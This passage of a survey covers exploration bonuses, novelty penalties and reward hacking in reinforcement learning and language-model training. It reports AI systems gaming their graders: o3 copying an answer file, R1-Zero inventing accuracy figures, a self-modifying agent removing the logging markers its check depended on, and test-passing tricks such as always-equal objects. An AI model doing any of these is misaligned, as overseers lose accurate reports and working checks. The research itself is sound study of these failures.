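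Recent audits of the tasks used to train and test coding models suggest that such checks would find many faults. A program called a verifier, often a set of tests, decides whether the model's solution earns a reward. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 solution attempts from one coding model's training data. In 19.4% of them, the solution passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a case the task description covers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) asked three advanced models to cheat on 1,860 tasks without showing them the verifiers, and confirmed exploits in 409 (22%).

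Neither audit used a novelty bonus. The models were told to look for cheats, and they already knew a lot about how tests fail. The results therefore support searching before training, but they don't show that curiosity is the best way to search. Searching also costs little compared with training. The first audit spent $14.36 on model calls to check solutions to one widely used benchmark.

A repaired verifier may reject honest solutions, so *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* checks every repair against legitimate solutions. Testers also need to know whether a repair worked, and a second search gives only weak evidence of that. Fuchs and colleagues found that two runs of their method discovered somewhat different strategies, so the second run can miss an exploit by chance. If a search finds a particular exploit half of the time, one run after a failed repair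 would miss it 50% of the time, and five runs in a row would all miss it about 3% of the time. Fuchs and colleagues recommend that a human tester imitate the original exploit, because the old agent may fail after any small change to the goalie, even if the weakness remains.

### Faults that the search does not count

The 90% coverage in Gordillo and colleagues' study refers to positions 5 metres apart. Finding a fault that depends on what the player does at a position, or for how long, doesn't raise that figure. A tester of this kind would mark the treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge as covered soon after entering it. The bug there doesn't take the player to a new position, so the bonus wouldn't encourage the tester to look for it.

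Software testers face this problem in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. *SoK* (2025), a review of fuzzing methods, notes that a fuzzer cannot find a flaw in code it has never run, but the fuzzer that runs the most code may not find the most bugs. One response is to define novelty differently. *CA2* (2026) gives a game-testing agent the call stack, the list of functions the game is currently running, which can differ between two moments that look alike on screen.

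According to *PIPETTE* (2026), trained red-teaming attackers can similarly satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies, and their coverage of unseen attacks stops growing during training. Its method keeps a dictionary of strategies and rewards the attacker for using ones not yet in it. Whether an attack counts as new then depends on the dictionary, since two attacks it describes in the same way count as one.

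A search can also reach a fault without anyone learning of it. *GBQA* (2026), a benchmark for game-testing agents, gives credit only for bugs that an agent reports in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce. Automatic detectors need a rule for what counts as a fault, and Lu and colleagues' 3-metre rule would miss a hole that leads somewhere close to the navigation mesh. Wuji, a game-testing system from 2019, used four detectors derived from 1,349 real bugs, according to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). It found three new bugs that developers confirmed, but detectors built from past bugs are likely to miss new kinds of fault.

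In Fuchs and colleagues' program, some agents learned to score without taking a shot, which the team had not expected. The program recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so it never recorded these goals, and later agents could keep earning the reward for them.

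## Language models: exploration bonuses, archives and reward hacking

Audits of the verifiers that grade coding models have found exploits in a large share of tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* confirmed at least one exploit in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used test of command-line agents. Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind, and since 2025 several groups have added exploration bonuses to this training. A bonus for unfamiliar outputs could also lead a model to a flaw in the grader.

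### Novelty in text

When a language model writes, its state is the text so far and its action is the next token, a word or part of one. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that this environment is unusually simple because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. When the model solves a maths problem without tools, nothing outside it is random.

Almost every state a language model reaches is new. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token texts. A plain visit count would therefore be about one everywhere, so a bonus needs some rule for treating different texts as the same. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, separates methods that measure novelty token by token from methods that measure it over a whole chain of reasoning. A third option is to measure it only on the final answer.

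Judging the novelty of single tokens takes little compute, but according to the survey it doesn't distinguish surprising wording from useful exploration, and a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text. This is another form of the noisy-TV problem, because a model can always type random characters, just as the agent in the maze could always change the channel.

Grouping texts too coarsely causes the opposite problem. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried sorting whole responses into cells by their sentence embeddings and counting visits to each cell. Most responses landed in the same few cells or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

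### Three bonuses for mathematical reasoning

Much of this work builds on GRPO, a policy-gradient method for language models. The model writes a group of responses to the same question and a program grades each one. The update then strengthens or weakens each response according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.5 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.35. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

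GRPO learns only from responses the model happens to sample, and training makes the samples less varied. Song, Kempe and Munos (*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, 2025) compared training runs with sampling the untrained model the same number of times. The trained models solved questions faster at first but solved fewer in total. Their answers also became less varied on questions they had never solved, even though those questions had produced no updates, because becoming more certain on one question makes a network more certain on others.

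Their remedy is a count bonus on final answers:

bonus = min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

Here N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to question x. The bonus is 1 the first time an answer appears and ½ the fourth time. Counting is practical because even with a large number of samples the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. Song and colleagues also exclude the answer itself from the update, so that training changes only the reasoning that leads up to it. Otherwise the model could collect the bonus by attaching arbitrary answers to the same reasoning, which they call bonus hacking.

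This bonus helped models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the cause is repeated visits to wrong answers. In a game with random events, an action is worth trying several times because its result can vary, but a wrong answer to a maths question stays wrong. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus the first three times it appears, nothing the fourth time, and a penalty after that. This version did better than plain GRPO on nearly all their measures, in tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They show the margins mainly as curves.

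Zhang and colleagues instead estimate how often the model has been in a similar state by training a second network on simulated coin flips. Each time the model passes through a state, the program draws 20 random numbers, each either 1 or −1, and trains the second network to predict them. The network's best prediction for a state with n visits is the average of the n draws, and the expected square of that average is 1/n. A state visited once gives 1, and a state visited 100 times gives about 0.01. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses the same method for training on human preferences, partly because the error in random network distillation is harder to interpret.

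The bonus for a response of l tokens is

bonus = √( (1/l) · Σ estimated 1/n )

where the sum runs over only some of the tokens. The program keeps the tokens with the highest estimates, drops isolated ones, and removes content unrelated to the task, such as repetition, code blocks in a maths answer, and rare characters that the model writes only to chase the bonus. It then compares the bonus with the rest of the group and adds it to the advantage.

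In tests on six sets of maths problems, this raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO, and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. On a test of writing database queries, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 63.0% with GRPO. Some of the larger gains are based on few questions. For example, the share of problems from a 2025 maths competition that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 50% to 60%, or three problems out of 30.

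Dai and colleagues use the model's own surprise. Their simpler bonus is the average of −log p over the tokens of a response, where p is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. A response whose tokens all had a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.11, and one whose tokens had a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.69. The total reward is

total reward = r + ω · min( |r| / κ, α · surprise )

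where r is the grader's reward, ω the weight of the bonus, and α a scale. The constant κ caps the bonus at a fraction of the grader's reward. With ω at 1 and κ at 4, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 0.25 for being surprising.

This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four sets of maths problems from 48.2% to 50.6%. The gain depended on reducing ω during training. With a constant ω, the average was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. The best schedule kept ω high early on and then abruptly cut it to zero.

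### What a bonus would do to an accepted exploit

None of the three papers reports among its main results how often the model exploited the grader. They measure accuracy and, in some cases, the variety of answers. Their maths graders compare a final answer with a known one by rule, which leaves little to exploit. The protections in the formulas guard against exploits of the bonus, which is also what Dai and colleagues mean by reward hacking. The papers therefore provide evidence that bonuses can modestly improve reasoning, but almost no evidence on whether bonuses lead models to flaws in the reward.

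Dai and colleagues prove that, among correct responses, the more surprising ones gain more probability relative to the others. "Correct" here means accepted by the grader, so if a flawed grader accepts an exploit, the bonus should strengthen it more than an honest solution, as long as the exploit is rarer.

In Zhang and colleagues' method, the cap limits this effect. The adjusted advantage of an accepted response can exceed the original by at most a fixed fraction, and a response with a negative advantage keeps a negative one. If every response in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so the capped bonus is zero too. The bonus can therefore make an exploit spread faster once the grader has accepted it, but it doesn't directly push the model toward an exploit that it has never sampled. It also doesn't push the model toward a correct solution that it has never sampled, although a bonus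 in Montezuma's Revenge is supposed to help an agent find such solutions.

Song and colleagues' method keeps a separate count of answers for each question. Suppose the grader accepts the same meaningless string on every question, and the program treats that string as an answer. The string would then be new on each of the 7,500 questions in one of their training sets, and its bonus would start at 1 each time. The bonus also restarts for an ordinary wrong answer such as 17, but the grader doesn't accept that answer on every question.

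### Which flaw a model samples first

Some language models are trained with another language model as the grader, and these graders can accept meaningless strings. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied graders that sometimes mark a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a maths problem, and asked which of these patterns a model would learn to exploit.

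Before training, they measured the share of the model's responses that consist of the pattern and the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. The product of these two shares and the number of responses per training step is the pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded uses to expect per step. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the model writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 75% of the time has an exposure of 1.92.

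The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Lyu and colleagues trained almost never wrote such things. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of 14 patterns, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given a total exposure below 0.03. Without intervention, the model exploited nothing within 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in a short preliminary training stage, using each pattern to replace 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples.

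After that, exploitation appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern that the model exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The model never came to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs. In six later runs with only two planted patterns, the model always exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first.

All 12 cases involved hard problems, which the untrained model solved only once or twice in eight tries. GRPO reinforces exploits more strongly on such problems because it scores each response relative to the others in its group. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit may be the only rewarded response in a group of eight, which gives it an advantage of about 2.5. If six of the eight are rewarded, each gets only about 0.54.

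This supports the view that flaws do little harm while the agent doesn't visit them. It also supports the worry about bonuses, because a bonus could make unusual responses more common, as the planted examples did. Strings like "{" are rare and surprising, which is what most of the bonuses reward. But Lyu and colleagues did not use a bonus, and the filters and caps in the methods above might prevent the effect.

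The first exploit doesn't always last. In three of the later runs, the model began to exploit the second planted pattern 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first. The judge accepted the second pattern more often, and by step 300 it had replaced the first, although its exposure before training was at most 1.46. Once most responses in a group use one exploit, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can score above the group's average. A designer who repairs only the predicted exploit may therefore face another one soon after.

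### When the exploit is nearer than the task

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied a case where the flaw is easy to find but the intended behaviour is not. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017 in which the reward the agent observes can differ from a hidden reward for what the designers want. The model receives the grid as text and a list of possible actions, and the prompt doesn't explain the goal or the reward.

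In one game, Boat Race, the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. Even without training in the game, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back again, and continued after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large open model, completed laps. In another game, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. All four large models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

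Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models did badly on both rewards, without the gap between them that appeared later. In Boat Race, models of every size learned the back-and-forth loop. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, while completing laps can earn a hidden reward of about 50. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25.

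They attribute this to too little exploration. The models already know how to read a grid and head for the nearest reward, so they settle on the first strategy that earns reward and never sample the intended one. Several attempts to change this failed. Prompting the model to consider unexplored regions delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. Showing the model ten past steps instead of two made no difference. A small entropy bonus had no effect on the exploits, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent. They did not test a novelty bonus.

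These results are evidence against the simple worry that more exploration leads to more reward hacking. The flaw was one step away, so exploring little did not protect against reward hacking. In the game of twenty states, the flaw is at the far end and the task is next to the start. Here the positions are reversed, so a bonus could in principle help the agent find the task.

However, better exploration without a better reward would probably not remove the exploit in Boat Race or Absent Supervisor. In Boat Race, the model that completed laps earned an observed reward of 24, while the trained models that looped earned 22, so an agent that tried both would have little reason to prefer laps. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more than the safe path whenever the supervisor is away, so training would not favour the safe path even if the agent discovered it.

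A third game, Island Navigation, is a clearer case of poor exploration, because its observed and hidden rewards are the same. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode early and avoids the penalty for each extra step. The largest model learned to reach the goal reliably in only one run, earning a reward of about 45. A bonus for unfamiliar tiles might well help, although the models also had few chances to see a better strategy because they trained on groups of only four attempts per update.

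### Shortcuts found while doing the work

In grid games the exploit lies on the way to the reward, while in tasks with files and tools a model may find it by looking around. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 language models on office-like jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every job has an honest solution, but most also have a shortcut of the sort that careless test designers leave behind. The benchmark doesn't train the models or give them a bonus for novelty.

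In one task, the model has to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log file, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, noticed the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them in two steps. This is directed exploration without a bonus. The model opened the file because it had learned in training what such a file was likely to contain, not because the file was unfamiliar. In the game of twenty states, a model that could read the game's code could go straight to the faulty state without searching.

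The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from examples, and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with similar gaps in all four kinds of task. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean experiment, because the two models differ in everything after the initial training. Comparisons of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic found a gap in the same direction, but those models differ in even more ways.

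The low rates are approximate at best. Each model attempted ten versions of each kind of job, with six steps each, so a single exploit in one kind of job would give a rate of 1.7%. That is hard to reconcile with V3's rates of 0.4% to 0.8%. The difference between 0.6% and 13.9% is large, but it comes from one author and one pair of models.

Models that show their reasoning gave an explicit justification in 72% of their exploits, usually that the shortcut was efficient. R1-Zero once invented plausible accuracy figures for a machine-learning model it had not trained, citing limited time. Turner's essay raises the question of whether such justifications show that a model wants reward, and the benchmark can't settle it.

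Thaman made tasks harder by lengthening the honest solutions while keeping the same shortcuts, so that a successful honest attempt took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. Every model's exploit rate rose, and two Claude models from Anthropic that had used no exploits before used them in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases. Closing off files and tightening the checks reduced the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss in task success.

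Models can also fool some graders with less tampering. According to *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks learn to produce outputs that satisfy the verifier's assumptions without doing the intended reasoning. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent trained against a language-model judge learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its messages, and the judge then accepted wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this.

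### Learning to predict the grader

Testing finished models doesn't reveal how they learned to find such flaws. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, followed models during training. They trained the models with GRPO on competition programming problems, without an exploration bonus, and graded their programs with an incomplete set of tests. There were three known ways to pass these tests without solving the problem: returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the program before the tests could fail, and changing the testing tool's settings. The models were given only the problem, not the tests or the list of faults. The researchers used a complete set of tests, which played no part in training, to check whether the programs worked.

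The main model had 14 billion parameters. Its pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

At regular intervals, Beigi and colleagues showed each version of the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them if it was wrong. Two other language models scored the answers. The model's scores passed a set threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting test results at about step 47, and for explaining exploits at about step 103. Frequent exploitation, which they define as exploits in at least 25% of programs in two checks in a row, began at about step 164.

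The answers also predicted later behaviour. Versions of the model that exploited the tests in under 5% of their programs, but scored high on all three questions, were exploiting them in 37% of programs 20 steps later. Versions that already exploited the tests in 15% to 30% of programs, but scored low on the questions, reached only 25%.

It is unclear whether the model worked out how the tests fail before it exploited them. In the paper's example, the model already submitted the object that equals everything at step 40, and its reasoning described this as a correct solution. By step 140, its reasoning described the program as failing to solve the problem but able to pass the tests. The model may have sampled the exploit first and learned to describe it afterwards. In either case, it reached the flaw without a novelty bonus.

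Two further experiments suggest that what the model had learned about the tests affects its behaviour. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three exploits partway through training, the model switched to the third, and its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. When they removed the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities, exploitation fell by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%.

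Repairing the reward after the model has learned the exploit is less effective than it seems. Switching to the complete tests reduced exploitation from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the model's scores on the questions hardly changed. When the flawed tests returned 80 steps later, frequent exploitation resumed after 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training, when the model still had to discover the exploit. These results cover three known faults in one kind of task, and the researchers do not claim that a model can exploit the grader only by predicting it.

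### Archives of programs

Language models can also search like Go-Explore, with an archive that stores programs instead of game states. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It changes its tools and instructions, while its language model stays fixed. The archive starts with one agent. In each round, the program chooses a parent from the archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the result on coding tasks. It keeps new agents that still work, even if they score worse than their parents.

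The chance of choosing a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of its offspring. The second factor is

weight = 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

so an agent with nine offspring gets a tenth of the weight of an equally good agent with none. As in Go-Explore, this preference only decides where the search continues. The agents' success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

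In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix its own tendency to claim it had run tests when it had not. They scored agents by checking the log for special markers that showed whether an agent had really used a tool. One of the resulting agents got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, although the instructions had said not to change them. This left the check with nothing to detect but did not solve the problem.

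The experiment doesn't establish that the archive caused this. A language model that reads the surrounding code can identify what a check depends on, and a search that kept only the best agent might have found the same trick. The archive does affect what happens afterwards. An agent that cheats successfully gets a high score and starts with no offspring, so the search is likely to choose it as a parent, and its descendants inherit the change. The exploit can spread this way without any update to the language model. The archive also records every change, so researchers can trace an exploit and remove the whole branch.

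AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in the same year, uses language models to propose changes to a program and scores the results with an automatic evaluator that the user supplies. Its database is designed to keep a variety of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones, an idea taken partly from MAP-Elites. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tried it with colleagues on many problems, reported that it was extremely good at finding exploits in their verification code.

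One problem was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The verifier accepted distances that agreed up to a tiny numerical error, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same point, where the differences were too small to detect. As with the flaws in simulated physics, a search that optimized only the score exploited the limits of the computer's precision instead of solving the problem. Tao's remedy was stricter verifiers, for example ones that use exact arithmetic.

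## Novelty used as a penalty

An exploration bonus adds a novelty score to the reward, which draws an agent to unfamiliar places. Subtracting the same score keeps it on familiar ground:

adjusted score = reward − weight × novelty

This novelty penalty makes sense if the reward is most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a program must choose between a familiar answer with a reward of 0.8 and a novelty of 0.1, and an unfamiliar one with a reward of 1.2 and a novelty of 0.9. With a weight of 1, the adjusted scores are 0.7 and 0.3, so the program picks the familiar answer. With a weight of 0.3, they are 0.77 and 0.93, so it picks the unfamiliar one. The choice changes at a weight of 0.5, where both answers score 0.75.

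The formula gives the same result whether the 1.2 reflects a better answer or a reward flaw. A larger flaw also requires a larger weight. In the game of twenty states, suppose every press of "right" has a novelty of 1. Ignoring discounting, the walk to the faulty state scores 100 − 20 × weight, so the weight must exceed 4.95 before "left", worth 1, is the better choice. If the faulty reward were a million, the weight would have to be about 50,000.

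### Agents that learn only from recordings

The penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without acting in the environment. This suits tasks such as driving or medical treatment, where trial and error is dangerous. The agent estimates the future return of each action, called Q, but for actions missing from the recordings the estimate is a guess. Some guesses are far too high, and the agent prefers the actions with the highest estimates. An agent that could act would try such an action, get a poor result and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't.

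Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, treated this as exploration in reverse. Subtracting novelty from the recorded rewards would do almost nothing, because every recorded action is familiar. The error enters when the learning rule looks ahead to the next state and assumes the agent will take the best action there. They therefore subtract the penalty at that point:

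target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of [ Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is an action available there, and b is that action's novelty times the weight. Suppose a recorded action in the next state has an estimated return of 5, and an unrecorded one has an estimate of 9 but would really return 2. Without a penalty, the rule passes the 9 back to the earlier state. A penalty of 6 lowers the unrecorded action's estimate to 3, so the rule passes back the 5 instead.

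Random network distillation (RND) was the obvious measure of novelty after doing well in Montezuma's Revenge, but in the researchers' tests on a simulated walking robot, its error was about the same for recorded and random actions. They switched to a network that compresses each action into a short code and then reconstructs it, and used its reconstruction error to measure novelty. On twelve sets of recordings of simulated walking and running, their agent averaged 50.3, where 100 is roughly expert performance, and CQL, a leading offline method, averaged 52.3. On twelve sets for a robot hand, their agent averaged 42.6 and CQL 40.3, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers chose the penalty weights that gave the best results on each group of tasks, which is hard to do when the agent can't be allowed to act.

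Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the novelty test and got the opposite result. RND separated recorded actions from random ones about as well as disagreement among 25 Q networks did. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that the predictor network had two fewer layers than the target network it had to imitate. They couldn't confirm that this caused the earlier result, because the earlier paper didn't list its final settings.

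Their agent still performed badly, although it could now detect unfamiliar actions. To find out why, they removed the Q estimates and trained the policy almost entirely to reduce its penalty. The policy should have learned to copy the recorded actions, but with most network designs it did not, and sometimes it moved further away from them. In a toy problem, they plotted the direction in which the penalty falls fastest from each possible action. With the original design, these directions were noisy and led to the recorded action only from close by. When they changed the target network to rescale and shift its processing of the action depending on the state, the directions led to the recorded action from everywhere.

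With this change, the agent averaged 85.2 on 18 sets of movement recordings. CQL scored 73.6, and EDAC, which can need up to 50 Q networks, also scored 85.2. On six harder maze tasks, the agent averaged 76.6. The best method without a large group of networks averaged 63.0, and the best method with one averaged 83.6. The agent's results in one maze varied by about 36 points between runs. A policy that learns in small steps evidently needs a penalty that steers it back toward familiar actions as well as marking unfamiliar ones.

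### Choosing among a language model's answers

A program that only picks from finished answers avoids that difficulty, because no policy has to learn from the penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) studied best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a question, a second network, the reward model, scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one.

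Reward models learn from comparisons between answers and may come to prefer long or tidy-looking ones. A larger N produces better candidates but also more odd ones that the reward model overrates, so accuracy first rises with N and then falls. The user can get a flawed answer this way even though the language model was never trained on the reward model's flaw.

The method has four steps:

1. It takes the first ten layers of the reward model as a fixed target, which turns each question and answer into a list of features.
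2. It trains a smaller predictor network to reproduce these features on at most 5,000 training examples, using answers that the language model itself wrote. Nobody has to mark the answers.
3. For each new answer, it measures novelty as the squared distance between the predictor's features and the target's.
4. It puts rewards and novelty on the same scale, subtracts the weighted novelty from the reward, and returns the answer with the highest result.

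The predictor stops learning before anyone uses it, so the penalty doesn't fade as an exploration bonus does.

The answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The main reward model, OASST, did better than two newer ones, although accuracy fell at large N for all three. The tests covered school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning puzzles (BigBench-Hard), but the predictor was trained only on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

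| Program selects by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Novelty penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage. Yu and colleagues report gains of 4.2% and 15.5%. Both are relative increases, and the larger one compares the combination's best result with the reward model's result at 512 answers. When both use 512 answers, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

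The combination did worse than the penalty alone on the two harder sets. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model picked a correct answer from 512 only 1.7% of the time, and the combination's accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's superficial preferences dominate its scores on such unfamiliar questions. A fixed penalty can't fully correct for this, and ignoring the reward model worked better here.

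Even on GSM8K, the best setting gave the reward model little influence. In the tests, a weight of 0 used only the reward model and a weight of 1 used only the penalty. At 512 answers, a weight of 0.2 gave 72.5%, only slightly above the 71.2% without a penalty, while 0.8 gave 81.0%. If the two weights add up to 1, a weight of 0.8 makes the penalty count four times as much as the reward model. The paper's appendix gives both 0.2 and 0.8 as the standard setting, but only 0.8 fits the main results.

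They also tried ordinary RND, with a random network as the target. At a weight of 0.8, it reached 74.9% at 512 answers, and its best result at any N was slightly below the reward model's own. They conclude that the target's features must relate to the task. On GSM8K, they compared the penalty with three other ways of softening the selection, including one that keeps the chosen answers statistically close to the model's usual output. The penalty was more stable than the others as N grew, and combining it with them gave about the same stability.

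Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first. Only the short answer ended with the result in the requested format. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to the easier problems contain the right number and that the penalty filters out badly formatted ones. A simple format check might therefore have produced part of the gain.

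### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, asked what a cautious agent could guarantee with unlimited computing power. Their agent considers many possible models of the world, assigns each a probability, and updates those probabilities as it observes. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, then follows the policy whose worst result among those models is best. It has no novelty score. They adapted this design from an older agent that explores by assuming the best case.

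Suppose there are three models with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An untried action gives a reward of 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third, while a familiar action gives 0.5 in all three. An agent that maximises average reward takes the untried action, which averages 0.81. The pessimistic agent also takes it if β is 0.8, because the first two models have a combined probability of 0.9. If β is 0.95, the agent must include the third model, so it chooses the familiar action.

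Because such an agent rarely tries anything new, it sometimes hands control to a mentor. It has the same long-run guarantees as Mentee, the agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses with equal probability between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

The main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

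1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to one particular imaginary world. This world behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens, and from then on it gives zero reward. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the two worlds. If β is close enough to 1, the imaginary world therefore stays among the models the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The designers don't need to describe the event, or even to recognise it.

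If w is one in a million, the theorem guarantees 99% safety only when β is at least 0.99999999. It also assumes that:

- the real world is among the models the agent considers from the start;
- these models include every world that a program can simulate within certain limits of time and memory, and a program can also check within similar limits whether the event has happened;
- the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some fixed amount above zero;
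- a mentor is available, and the designers trust the mentor not to cause the event.

The theorem doesn't cover an event that has already happened, such as a flaw the mentor once used. Cohen and Hutter also give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent, though they hope approximations will keep some of the protection.

They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. If the mentor in the game of twenty states always pressed "left", and a small constant kept every reward above zero, the agent would almost certainly never reach the faulty state, so it would also miss a genuine reward of 100 in the same place.

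### Lost answers, familiar flaws and false familiarity

Every novelty penalty has this drawback. If the unfamiliar answer in the opening example is worth 1.2, a weight of 1 loses 0.4 in value. A strong penalty on unfamiliar screens would keep an agent in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The GSM8K results suggest that the loss can be small when a task needs only ordinary answers, but they don't cover tasks where the best answer is unusual.

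A penalty also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw through familiar behavior. If a flawed answer has a reward of 1.2 and a novelty of 0.1, it scores 1.1 with a penalty weight of 1 and beats both answers in the example. Yu and colleagues define familiarity by the language model's own answers, so any exploit the model often produces counts as familiar. Such a penalty would hardly have discouraged GPT-5-mini's back-and-forth loop in Boat Race.

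Their theorem excludes this case by assuming that the reward model is exactly right within a familiar region and wrong only to the extent that an answer, represented as a point in space, lies outside it. If the penalty is large enough to cover the greatest possible overestimate, the amount by which the chosen answer falls short of the best one becomes a negligible fraction of the best answer's value as N grows. Without the assumption, the adjusted score is another imperfect reward, and Skalse and colleagues' results on hackable rewards apply to it too.

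The novelty estimate can also be wrong. Nikulin and colleagues found that a predictor larger than its target sometimes matches the target's output even on unfamiliar actions. Burda and colleagues had earlier tested for this problem with handwritten digits. In the language-model tests, the two most complex predictors reproduced the target's features best but led to lower accuracy at 512 answers (78.4% and 80.2%) than the simpler ones (81.3% to 82.2%).

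Selection makes such errors worse, because picking the answer with the highest adjusted score favours answers whose novelty the predictor underestimates. If 512 answers were equally good and differed only in random, normally distributed errors, the selected answer's error would be about three standard deviations in its favour.

The noisy-TV problem also occurs in reverse. If the penalty is the error in predicting what happens next, the agent will always avoid flipping a fair coin, even if the flip is harmless.

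Yu and colleagues tested the penalty only on finished answers. Using it as a reward in training would also favour answers that exploit the predictor's mistakes. Yu and colleagues suggest trying the same signal in training with the opposite sign, as a bonus for new behaviour.
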